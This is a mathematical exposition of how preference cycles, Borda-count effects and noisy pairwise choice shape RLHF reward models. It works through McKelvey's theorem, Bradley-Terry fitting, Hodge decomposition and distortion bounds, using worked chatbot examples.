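Brandt and colleagues cite a 1972 paper by the statistician Colin Blyth for the rule of preferring whichever option is more likely to turn out better. Samuelson had criticised this rule for producing cycles. Blyth also described a paradox that doesn't involve a cycle. An option can be the favourite against each rival separately, yet be the least likely to be the best of them all. Suppose A always gives 3, while B and C are independent, follow the same distribution and never tie. Each gives a result below 3 with probability 0.55 and above 3 with probability 0.45. A beats each of them with probability 0.55, but it is the best of the three only when both B and C fall below 3, which has probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. B and C are each the best with probability of about 0.35.

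So a developer who shows judges two answers at a time would choose A, while one who shows them three and asks for the best would choose B or C, even though the judges' opinions are the same. We can't tell from either choice which option has the highest average, because that depends on how far the results of B and C are above or below 3.

### McKelvey's theorem

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that a series of majority votes can lead almost anywhere. Policies are points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as the level of taxes and the size of the army, and any point can be proposed. Each of three or more voters has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. They vote sincerely between two policies at a time. If every policy loses to some other policy, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, even one that every voter likes less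 than the starting point.

The condition that every policy loses to some other policy usually holds. With three voters in a plane, it fails only if their ideal points lie on a straight line. With more voters, a policy is unbeaten only if their ideal points balance around it, and small changes would normally upset that balance.

Suppose three users care about two features of a chatbot, such as the length and formality of its answers, each measured on a scale with an arbitrary zero. User 1's ideal is (0, 0), user 2's is (12, 0) and user 3's is (0, 12). Each user's utility is minus the squared distance from their ideal to the chatbot's position.

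| Chatbot | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | −32 | −80 | −80 | −64 |
| (7, 7) | −98 | −74 | −74 | −82 |
| (7, −6) | −85 | −61 | −373 | −173 |
| (17, 4) | −305 | −41 | −353 | −233 |
| (−16, 4) | −272 | −800 | −320 | −464 |

Each version beats the one before it by two votes to one. After four steps, all three users are far worse off than at the start.

The proof constructs the steps by reflection. Moving the chatbot to its mirror image across the line through two users' ideal points leaves it exactly as far from both ideals as before, so stopping slightly short of the mirror image makes both users a little better off. The third user may lose a great deal. The three lines through pairs of ideal points form a triangle instead of meeting at a single point, so a suitable series of reflections carries the chatbot further and further out. Once it is farther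 from every user's ideal than some chosen target is, the target wins unanimously, so the route can end anywhere.

McKelvey proved that a route exists, but not that voters would take it. Someone who knew everyone's preferences and controlled the order of proposals could steer the votes to almost any outcome. In the example, they would have to choose the proposals carefully, because two thirds of users would also vote for many changes that bring the chatbot back towards the middle.

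Real legislatures seldom drift like this. Kenneth Shepsle's 1979 explanation is that institutions restrict which proposals can come to a vote, for example by letting each vote change only one dimension. In the chatbot example, separate votes on length and formality end at (0, 0), because two of the three users have an ideal of 0 on each scale. No change to a single feature can then win. The one-dimension rule prevents the drift to an average utility of −464, but it also blocks a move from (0, 0) to (4, 4), which users 2 and 3 would both prefer and which would raise average utility from −96 to −64. RLHF's penalty for moving too far from the starting model also restricts the agenda by discouraging distant options, although it doesn't rule out cycles among nearby ones.

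A developer with no agenda might keep the current version until a randomly chosen challenger beats it. Laslier and Laslier (2018) report in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* that, in the long run, this process visits every member of the top cycle and nothing else. The top cycle is the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside the group. If one option beats all the others, it is the only member and the process stops there. Otherwise the process never settles. They cite McKelvey's finding that the top cycle is usually very large.

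In the rotating example, all four options belong to the top cycle, including option 3, which everyone likes less than option 0. The long-run shares of time are 30% at option 0, 40% at option 1, 20% at option 2 and 10% at option 3. Average utility over time is about −0.37, which is worse than staying at option 0 but much better than the −1 at the end of the chosen sequence.

### The chance of a cycle among many answers

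Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study how likely cycles are when a panel of judges ranks the answers to one request. They prove that, with at least three judges and n answers, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. It is the number of answers that has to grow, not the number of judges.

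The result assumes that each judge has a strict ranking of all n answers and that the judges' rankings are independent. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely, and the same two constants work whenever there are at least three judges. A more general version uses the Luce model, which gives each answer a weight between two fixed positive limits. Each judge draws a first-place answer with probability proportional to its weight, then draws second place from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. In this version, the constants depend on the limits and on the number of judges.

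A short calculation shows why the probability rises so fast. Three judges who rank three answers at random produce a cycle with probability 1/18. If we split 300 answers into 100 separate groups of three, the rankings in different groups are independent, so the probability that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. With 30 answers, the same argument shows that the probability of a cycle is at least 43%.

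A developer can sometimes settle on one answer even when others form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. A developer who reached the fourth answer would stay there. However, they also prove that such a winner becomes rare as the number of answers, n, grows. With three judges, the probability that one answer beats all the others shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. When there is no winner and there are no ties, every answer loses to some other answer, so a developer can always switch to one that beats the current answer.

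Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, because a single score rules out cycles, but their own model gives a reason for caution. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the answers' weights. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. The cycles in the theorem therefore come from which judges happen to be on the panel. If the weights all differ and the set of answers is fixed, the majority votes of a large enough panel will almost certainly follow the order of the weights, with no cycles. The cycles are real if the judges on the panel are the only people the chatbot serves, but they may be mostly chance if the judges are a sample from a large population.

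The majority preferences of a whole population can form a cycle, as Condorcet's example shows. Three answers have six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a cycle. This estimate assumes that every division is equally likely, but there is no reason to expect that of real populations.

### Preferences that exclude cycles

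In 1948 the economist Duncan Black published the best-known condition that excludes cycles, which is that preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be arranged on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. People might rank answers by length in this way, with some preferring short answers and others long ones, but nobody preferring both extremes to the middle.

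With an odd number of judges, single-peaked preferences can't produce a cycle. If any three options are labeled left, middle and right by their order, no judge ranks the middle one last, so every judge who prefers left to middle also prefers middle to right. If these judges are a majority, left beats both others. By the same reasoning, if right beats middle, it also beats left. If neither end beats the middle, the middle beats both. In every case one option beats the other two, so the three don't form a cycle.

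This also rules out longer cycles, because Liu and colleagues show that any cycle contains a cycle of three when there are no ties. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and the cycle continues through other options back to a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a beats c, dropping b leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating the argument eventually leaves a cycle of three.

In Condorcet's example, each answer is last in somebody's ranking, so no arrangement of the answers on a line makes the preferences single-peaked. McKelvey's voters each have a single ideal, as voters with single-peaked preferences do, but in two dimensions this isn't enough to prevent cycles.

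Average utility can fall even when preferences are single-peaked. In the fixed-minority example, the rankings are single-peaked when the options are in numerical order, but average utility falls at every step.

The condition also does not carry over from answers to policies that choose among answers at random. In the earlier example of voters on a line, nearly everyone preferred a coin toss between the two ends to the middle option. Suppose equal numbers of voters favour each end, and the one voter who favours the middle slightly prefers the left end to the right. Then the coin toss beats the middle, the middle beats the left end by one vote, and the left end beats the coin toss by one vote.

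## What a reward model learns from such a sequence

Because single scores can't reproduce a cycle, the scores fitted to cyclic votes depend heavily on which pairs the judges compared.

### Fitting the two examples

Suppose a developer compares each option in the rotating example only with the one before it, and collects enough votes to measure each win probability precisely. Every new option wins two thirds of its comparisons, so each fitted score is ln 2, or about 0.69, above the previous one. The model then predicts all three measured probabilities exactly. Nobody compared options 0 and 3, but option 3 scores 3 ln 2 more than option 0, so the model predicts that option 3 would win with probability 8/9. The true probability is 0, because all three users prefer option 0.

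The fixed-minority example has the same three win probabilities, so it gives the same scores. These scores predict that option 3 beats option 0 with probability 8/9. The true probability is 2/3, so the prediction is too high but correct about which option wins more often.

Now suppose the developer compares all six pairs equally often. This table shows the fitted scores. Option 0's score is set to 0 because only differences between scores matter.

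| | Average utility, both examples | Score from successive pairs, both examples | Score from all pairs, rotating example | Score from all pairs, fixed-minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 1 | −1/3 | 0.69 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Option 2 | −2/3 | 1.39 | −0.70 | 0.70 |
| Option 3 | −1 | 2.08 | −1.06 | 1.06 |

In the rotating example, the scores now fall in the same order as average utility. In the fixed-minority example, they still rise, but only about half as fast as before.

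When judges compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores depend only on each option's win total, the sum of its win probabilities against the others. The win totals for options 0 to 3 are 2, 5/3, 4/3 and 1 in the rotating example, and 1, 4/3, 5/3 and 2 in the fixed-minority example.

More comparisons can fix the failure caused by a cycle, but they still don't show the reward model how much people care. In the rotating example, the extra pairs show that users turn against the later options. In the fixed-minority example, they show only that users 1 and 2 outnumber user 3, which the earlier pairs already showed.

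The developer can correct the rotating example without using all six pairs by adding only the comparison between the first and last options, provided it is run more than a third as often as each step. At exactly a third, all four scores are equal. If the developer runs it as often as each step, the scores fall by about 0.36 from one option to the next.

The wrong order can also return when judges compare all six pairs. If they compare each neighbouring pair more than about 4.2 times as often as each of the other pairs, the reward model again scores option 3 higher than option 0.

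*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same sensitivity in a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A gets the highest score if the data omit the comparison between A and C, B if they omit the one between A and B, and C if they omit the one between B and C. The omitted pair therefore determines which answer the chatbot learns to give.

A developer might not recognise the corrected scores as an improvement, because a common test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the option a judge preferred. In the rotating example, scores in the order of average utility match the judge's choice only a third of the time on successive pairs and 56% of the time on all pairs. The order 1, 0, 3, 2 predicts the most choices and is right 67% of the time.

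### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank alternatives by their Borda counts if judges compare every pair equally often and the model can give each alternative any score. The proof starts from a property of the best fit. For every alternative a, the sum over all the other alternatives c satisfies

Σ 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = Σ P(a beats c).

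The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually has. If the prediction were too low for some alternative, raising that alternative's score would improve the fit.

At the best fit, if *a* has a higher actual win total than *b*, it also has a higher score. Suppose its score were no higher. The model would then give *a* no better chance than *b* against any third alternative, and at most an even chance against *b* itself, so its predicted win total for *a* would be no higher than for *b*. This is a contradiction, because predicted and actual totals are equal at the best fit. The same reasoning shows that alternatives with equal win totals have equal scores.

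If an alternative wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. The theorem therefore adds a small penalty for large scores, which doesn't change the order.

The Borda count never ranks an option above one that everybody prefers to it. In the rotating example, everybody prefers option 0 to option 3. Anyone who prefers option 3 to another option therefore also prefers option 0 to that option, so option 0 does at least as well against every other option. Option 0 also wins the direct comparison with option 3, so with complete data the count always ranks option 0 higher, reflecting the loss everybody suffers in moving from option 0 to option 3.

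The rest of the order can depend on which other options are in the data. Suppose the developer adds three near-copies of option 2 to the rotating example. Option 3 beats each copy with probability 2/3, and option 1 beats each with probability 1/3. Option 3's win total rises from 1 to 3, and option 1's rises from 5/3 to 8/3. Option 3 now scores higher than option 1, even though option 3 has lower average utility. A chatbot that produces many similar answers could distort its own reward model in this way.

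Judges can also influence the order by misreporting their preferences, a problem voting theorists have long known about in the Borda count. In the rotating example, user 2 likes option 1 best. If user 2 pretended to like option 0 least, option 0's win total would fall from 2 to 4/3, below option 1's 5/3.

### When the order matches average utility

In the rotating example, each option's win total is exactly 2 more than its average utility because each user's four utilities are one unit apart. In the fixed-minority example, user 3's utilities are three units apart, but each place in a user's ranking still adds the same amount to the Borda count.

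An alternative's Borda count is the share of alternatives it outranks, averaged over judges. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives too little weight to extreme utilities if each judge's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, because an alternative that is already better than nearly all the others can become far better without overtaking many more.

Their theorem on when the fitted order matches average utility assumes that hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every alternative. It also assumes that the difference between two alternatives' variations has some chance of being arbitrarily close to zero, so that even a tiny lead in average utility affects which one wins. Under these assumptions, the alternative with the higher average wins more than half of its direct comparisons with the other and does at least as well against any third alternative.

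It isn't enough for every majority vote to agree with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three alternatives:

| | Possible utilities | Average utility | Win total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| b | 3 with probability 0.9, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| c | always 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Here a beats b and c with probability 0.6 each, and b beats c with probability 0.9. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, yet b gets the highest score because it beats c so reliably. A developer who compared only a and b would have correctly chosen a, so extra comparisons can introduce an error as well as remove one.

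A simulation also tested the theorem, using the numbers from 0 to 1 as alternatives. A number below 0.8 had a utility equal to its value for every judge, while a number of 0.8 or more had a utility of twice its value for half of the judges and zero for the rest. Average utility therefore rose steadily up to 1. But the Borda count fell from about 0.9 just below 0.8 to 0.45 at 0.8, and recovered only to 0.55 at 1. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, so maximising them would select an alternative with an average utility just under 0.8 instead of 1.

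In the same paper, the researchers also trained language-model reward models on judgements of helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. This happened 52.4% of the time with helpfulness data, 3.7% with harmlessness data and 25.1% with both. The 25.1% figure fits the idea that the model trained on both averages over the two criteria, but other ways of averaging could also produce it.

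### Ratings recover what comparisons lose

If judges' ratings equal their utilities, the developer can fit scores by least squares, choosing for each alternative the score s that minimises the average squared difference between s and the ratings. That average equals the squared difference between s and the mean rating, plus a term that doesn't depend on s. The best score is therefore the mean rating, which is the average utility. In both the rotating and fixed-minority examples, the scores are 0, −1/3, −2/3 and −1.

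Comparisons alone can't always show which option has the higher average utility, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with only two alternatives. Suppose a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, b is worth 3 to half of the judges and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. The votes split evenly in both populations, but ratings would distinguish them.

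Ratings lose this advantage if each judge rates options only relative to their own best and worst options, because the fixed-minority averages then rise at every step, as the earlier rescaling showed.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Usually no set of scores reproduces all the win probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues show exactly what the fitting procedure minimises in that case. For a pair with true win probability p and predicted probability q, the mismatch is

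p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The fitted scores minimise its average over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often judges compare it.

Pairs that nobody compares don't count toward the average mismatch. If a developer compares only successive options in the rotating example, the average mismatch is therefore zero, even though the prediction for option 3 against option 0 is badly wrong. Over all six pairs, the same rising scores have an average mismatch of 0.54. Giving every option the same score would reduce this to 0.16, and the best possible scores would reduce it only to about 0.12.

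In the fixed-minority example, the best scores have an average mismatch of 0.009. The Bradley–Terry model therefore fits the votes much better in the example where it ranks the options in the wrong order. A close fit is evidence that a single score can summarise the votes, not that the score measures average utility.

A perfect fit can even result from how the developer put the data together. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the winning and losing answers come independently from two sources. A developer could produce such data without any judge reading the answers, by taking all the winners from a strong model and all the losers from a weak one. An answer's score would then be the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is to produce it than the weak model is.

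The choice of pairs also affects random error. In a chain of comparisons, the estimated gap between the first and last options is the sum of the estimated steps, so the errors accumulate. Pukdee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks as the comparisons connect the alternatives more closely. In their simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably poor when the items were poorly connected, but close connections didn't guarantee that it would be good. More votes on the same pairs reduce random error, but they would not correct the prediction of 8/9 in the rotating example.

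### Separating scores from cycles

A developer can measure how much of the data a single score per option explains. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses a Hodge decomposition to split comparisons into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part. One version starts with the margin for each pair, the share of votes for one option minus the share for the other. Least squares finds the scores whose differences come closest to these margins. In what remains, each option's wins and losses cancel out.

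With equal numbers of comparisons for all pairs, an option's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options. In the rotating example, the scores are 1/4, 1/12, −1/12 and −1/4, which gives this split:

| | Margin | Score part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 over option 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Option 2 over option 1 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Option 3 over option 2 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
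| Option 0 over option 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Option 0 over option 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Option 1 over option 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The circular part is a single loop through all four options. It hides the decline because it adds 1/2 to a score part of −1/6 at each step, so each option beats the last by 1/3 instead of losing to it by 1/6. The circular part accounts for 1 of the 14/9 total of squared margins, or 64%.

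Jiang and colleagues treat a small circular part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking and a large one as a sign that no reasonable ranking exists. They stress that cycles can be a real feature of people's preferences, not just noise. But the size of the circular part can be a poor guide to whether the ranking matches average utility. It is only 17% of the total in the fixed-minority example, where the ranking is the reverse of average utility, and 64% in the rotating example, where the ranking is correct.

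The circular part is 17% in the fixed-minority example, even though the example contains no cycle. This is because scores imply that a larger lead should bring a larger margin, but option 3 beats option 0 by the same margin as it beats option 2. A circular part shows only that the margins don't add up, so the developer still has to check whether any majorities form a loop.

Data that compare each option only with the one before it always pass the test, whatever the users' preferences are. The developer can give option 0 any score, then choose each later option's score to match its margin over the previous one. Every margin then fits exactly, so the circular part is zero. A contradiction can appear only if the data also include a comparison that closes a loop, such as option 2 against option 0.

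Even then, the loop may need to be long. In the version of the rotating example with 100 users, each option beats the one j steps earlier with probability 1 − j/100. A developer could compare every new option with the previous 49, see the newer one win a majority each time and find no cycle, although 100 steps leave everyone worse off. The win rates would provide a clue, because if a single score explained the votes, each option should do better against older options than against its predecessor. Here its win rate falls from 99% to 51%.

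Many cycles are less serious because they involve only options of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The ranking between the groups is then sound even though the rankings within them are unreliable. In a rotating sequence, by contrast, neighbouring options look well ordered, and the contradiction appears only between options that are far apart in the sequence.

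*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar split into the reward model itself by adding a circular term to the usual difference between scores. This improved accuracy over ordinary reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, by 1.23% for one small model. But a circular term would also improve the fit in the fixed-minority example, so the improvement isn't strong evidence that the judges' preferences contained cycles.

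### Richer representations expose more cycles

The theorems so far assume that the model can give each answer its own score. In practice, a neural network first converts an answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that list. Two answers with the same representation therefore get the same score.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, identify two sources of error when a reward model learns from cyclic preferences. Their example has three answers in a cycle, where each beats the next with probability 2/3. If the representation doesn't distinguish the first answer from the third, the model must wrongly predict an even split between them. If it distinguishes all three, the model still can't match all three probabilities. Each win has log-odds of ln 2, so the total around the cycle is 3 ln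 2, but the model's log-odds are differences between scores, which always add up to zero around a cycle.

In general, the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss is the sum of two terms:

- The embedding loss is the mismatch between the true win probabilities and their averages over answers that the representation doesn't distinguish.
- The agreement cost is the mismatch between those averages and the predictions from the scores.

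A more detailed representation reduces the first term but can increase the second, because it exposes cycles that the averages had hidden. In the example with three answers, the extra detail only moves error from the first term to the second, and the lowest possible total is about 0.057 per pair of different answers with either representation.

Dong and colleagues measured both terms on simulated data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations. The embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representations became more detailed. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so they conclude that the most detailed representation may not be the best.

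However, if a richer representation keeps all the information in a simpler one, the model can still use the simpler one's scores. With unlimited data, exact fitting and no limits on the scores, the best total therefore can't increase. Any increase must come from limited data, imperfect fitting or restrictions on the scores, such as the limits on score differences that Dong and colleagues' main theorem assumes.

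The total also measures only how well the model predicts votes. In the fixed-minority example, a representation that distinguishes all four options gives a total of almost zero, and the reward model then pushes the chatbot towards option 3. A representation that failed to distinguish them would predict the votes less well but would not push the chatbot away from option 0.

### One label for each pair

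Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well in practice, even though the Borda count can overrule majorities, because developers usually pay only one person to label each pair. Every observed win probability is then either 0 or 1, and an alternative's win total is the number of opponents it beats.

If judges label every pair exactly once, an alternative that beats all n − 1 others gets the highest fitted score, because it has n − 1 wins and no other alternative can have more than n − 2. If the labels contain no cycles, they form a complete ranking, and the scores reproduce it.

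Each pair in this theorem has only one label, so the majority is a single user's choice. In the fixed-minority example, two thirds of users prefer option 3 to each of the others. If a randomly chosen user labels each pair, option 3 wins all three of its comparisons only 30% of the time. If the labels form a ranking, the fitted scores will reproduce it, whether or not most users share it.

Single labels can even produce a result that everyone would reject. In the rotating example, every user prefers option 0 to option 3. But if the users who label the other pairs happen to prefer options 1 and 2 to option 0, and option 3 to options 1 and 2, then option 3 has two wins and option 0 only one. This happens with probability 4/81, or about 5%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail to preserve unanimous preferences. In their example, three labels form a cycle and all three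 answers get the same score, although every available label comparing the first two answers favours the first.

The theorem also requires a label for every pair. If the developer labels only pairs of successive versions, once each, and the newer version always wins, the scores rise along the sequence. Because a neural network applies what it learns from one request to similar ones, labels from different people on similar requests can act like several labels on one pair. When they do, win probabilities again fall between 0 and 1, and the Borda count applies again.

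Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" because it results from saving money on labels. They propose that developers who collect several labels per pair replace those labels with a single majority label. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many opponents they beat. In the rotating example, options 0 and 1 each beat two opponents and options 2 and 3 each beat one, so the scores no longer separate option 0 from option 1, or option 2 from option 3. In the fixed-minority example, the Copeland rule ranks the options 3, 2, 1, 0, the reverse of their order by average utility.

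## How much average utility can be lost: bounds under noisy choice

In the rotating and fixed-minority examples, users always pick the option that is better for them. Real users often waver between answers they like about equally. This wavering helps the developer, because a user who slightly prefers the new option and picks it only 55% of the time adds less to its majority than one who always picks it. Gölz and colleagues use this effect to calculate how much average utility a developer can lose by relying on comparisons.

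### Choices that depend on the size of the difference

In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, and picks x over y with probability

σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to each user separately, with that user's own utilities u(x) and u(y), so users can disagree to any extent. The number β sets how sharply choices respond to utility, and as it grows, users come closer to always picking the option they value more. A user with β = 1 picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 73% of the time, and a user with β = 5 does so 99.3% of the time.

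The rotating example fits this model if all three users start with a utility of 0.6 and each step raises two users' utilities by 0.2 each and lowers the third's by 0.6. All utilities then stay between 0 and 1, and the average falls from 0.6 to 0.4 over three steps. This table shows how often the new option beats the previous one.

| β | A user who gains 0.2 picks the new option | The user who loses 0.6 picks it | Win probability |
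|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 35.4% | 0.485 |
| 5 | 73.1% | 4.7% | 0.503 |
| 10 | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.588 |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 0.667 |

The new option wins only when β exceeds about 4.8. Below that, the two users who gain are too unsure of their choices to outvote the one who loses, so the old option correctly wins.

Noise helps because σ is almost a straight line near zero. For a small difference d, the user picks the better option with probability about 1/2 + (β/4)d. If σ were straight everywhere, the win probability would be 1/2 plus β/4 times the difference in average utility, and the option with the higher average would always win. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the curve flattens, and large differences add less to the win probability per unit of utility than small ones. Halpern and colleagues point out that only a linear choice rule would make win probabilities a reliable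 guide to average utility.

The size of the steps therefore matters only when users make errors in choosing. If each step gave two users 0.02 utility and took 0.06 from the third, the new option would win only 49.2% of comparisons at β = 5. It would win a majority only if β exceeded 48.

All of this depends on users making fewer mistakes when the options differ more in utility. If they picked the worse option 10% of the time regardless of the difference, the new option would win 63% of comparisons at any step size, and the noise would carry no information about strength of preference.

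### The most that one winning step can cost

Gölz and colleagues compare the curve with two straight lines. Let h = σ(β) − 1/2, the amount by which the probability exceeds one half when the utility difference is 1, the largest possible.

- If x is better than y for a user by d, the user picks x with probability at most 1/2 + (β/4)d. The curve bends downwards to the right of zero, so it stays below its tangent at zero.
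- If x is worse than y for a user by d, the user picks x with probability at most 1/2 − hd. The curve bends upwards to the left of zero, so it stays below the straight line joining its points at differences of −1 and 0.

The second line is less steep than the first, so h is no greater than β/4. Write A(x) for the average utility of x and p for the probability that x wins a comparison with y. The linearization lemma states that

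p − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × A(x) − h × A(y).

The proof first bounds each user's probability of picking x, minus one half. If x is at least as good as y for that user, the first line gives an upper bound of (β/4)u(x) − (β/4)u(y). Replacing the second β/4 with the smaller number h can only raise this bound, because u(y) isn't negative. If x is worse, the second line gives h × u(x) − h × u(y), and replacing the first h with β/4 can only raise it, because u(x) isn't negative. Both cases therefore give the upper bound (β/4)u(x) − h × u(y), and averaging over all users gives the lemma.

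If x beats y, the left side is positive, so (β/4)A(x) must be greater than h × A(y). Dividing by β/4 gives

A(x) > A(y)/D, where D = (β/4)/h = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

So an option that wins has at least 1/D of the average utility of the option it beats. D is the factor by which comparisons overvalue tiny utility differences relative to the largest ones. At β = 5, a tiny gain shifts the probability that a user picks the new option by 1.25 per unit of utility, while a loss of a full unit shifts it by only 0.49. D is the ratio of these two shifts, about 2.53. It is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 5.00 at β = 10.

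### From one step to a sequence

The bound for sequences is a derivation from the lemma. Suppose each option beats the one before it, and write Aₖ for the average utility of option k. Each step keeps at least 1/D of the average, so k steps keep at least 1/Dᵏ of it:

Aₖ > A₀/Dᵏ.

At β = 5, the bound guarantees only about 1/16 of the original average after three steps. For the rescaled rotating example, this means an average of at least 0.037, but the actual average after three steps is 0.4. The bound doesn't show that any sequence falls to this minimum.

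In fact, no sequence of three steps can. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) show, as part of a proof about the Copeland rule, that two winning steps in a row leave A₂ ≥ (A₀ − A₁)/D, so a large fall in the first step limits the fall in the second. Since A₂ is also at least A₁/D, adding the two inequalities gives A₂ ≥ A₀/(2D). At β = 5, two steps therefore keep at least 1/5.07 of the average, compared with 1/6.42 from the simple bound.

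The same reasoning extends to a third step. From option 1 to option 3 there are again two winning steps, so A₁ ≤ 2D × A₃. The third step also gives A₂ ≤ D × A₃, and the inequality for the first two steps gives A₀ − A₁ ≤ D × A₂. Together these give

A₀ ≤ D² × A₃ + 2D × A₃, or A₃ ≥ A₀/(D(D + 2)).

At β = 5 the floor after three steps rises from about 1/16 to about 1/11.5. This is still only a floor.

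Average utility falls much more slowly in the infinite sequence that Gölz and colleagues constructed for three users. At β = 5, it drops from 0.333 to 0.162 in ten steps, while the simple bound would allow it to fall below one ten-thousandth of its starting value. It takes more than 200 steps to reach a tenth of that value. By then, each new option wins only about 50.01% of comparisons, and a developer would need tens of millions of votes to tell this from a tie.

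A developer can protect average utility by requiring each new option to win by a clear margin. By the lemma, an option that beats y with probability p has an average utility of at least A(y)/D + 4(p − 1/2)/β. If every new option must win at least 60% of comparisons, then at β = 5 its average is at least 1/D of the previous option's average plus 0.08. If average utility starts above 0.13, it can then never fall below 0.13. Without noise there is no such floor, as the 100-user version of the rotating example shows.

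### Why no method can do better with one comparison per user

The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D for every number of options, even with unlimited users.

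Their proof uses many options, one of which is special. A small group of users values the special option at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and each of the others at a tiny amount ε. The size of the small group is chosen so that its strong preference exactly cancels the weak preference of the rest:

size of small group × (σ(β) − 1/2) = size of the rest × (σ(βε) − 1/2).

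With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the small group makes up about 2.5% of users. The special option has an average utility of 0.0247, and each of the others has 0.0098, which is lower by a factor of 2.53.

The special option wins half of its comparisons with any other option. The other options also win half of their comparisons with each other, because every user values them equally. So each comparison is a fair coin toss, whichever pair the developer chooses, and the data have the same distribution whichever option is special.

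Any method that uses these coin tosses must give at least one of the m options a probability of 1/m or less. If that option is the special one, the method nearly always misses it. The ratio is then at least 2.20 with 10 options and at least 2.50 with 100. This lower bound approaches D as the number of options grows and ε shrinks. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) confirms that the limit holds even if the developer chooses each pair based on earlier answers.

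A second comparison from each user can break the tie, because members of the small group pick the special option nearly every time. Suppose each user compares the special option with two others, and the two choices are independent given the user's utilities. At β = 5, a user picks the special option both times with probability 25.6%, compared with 25% if each choice were a fair coin flip. A developer with enough users could detect this difference.

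But many familiar methods still can't do better than D. Gölz and colleagues extend the proof to every method that gives an option at most a 1/m chance of being chosen if it loses to all the others. They raise ε very slightly, so that the special option narrowly loses every comparison but has by far the highest average utility. The sensible-sounding rule of never picking an option that loses to all the others therefore excludes the best option here.

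A developer with many repeated comparisons from the same person could work out that person's utilities up to a constant and avoid the loss entirely. Less data may be enough under extra assumptions. Halpern and colleagues describe some results in which two comparisons per person identify the mix of users, and others in which asking for the best of three answers does. They add that how long a person takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is.

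### How much RLHF can lose

If nothing limits how far RLHF can move the policy, the trained policy always gives the answer with the highest fitted score, which is the one with the highest Borda count. Call this answer w, and call the answer with the highest average utility the best answer. Let M be the average utility of the answers that judges compare these two answers with.

Since w wins at least half of its comparisons on average, the lemma gives D × A(w) ≥ M. Since w also has at least as high a Borda count as the best answer, applying the lemma to both gives

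D × A(w) + (D − 1) × M ≥ A(best).

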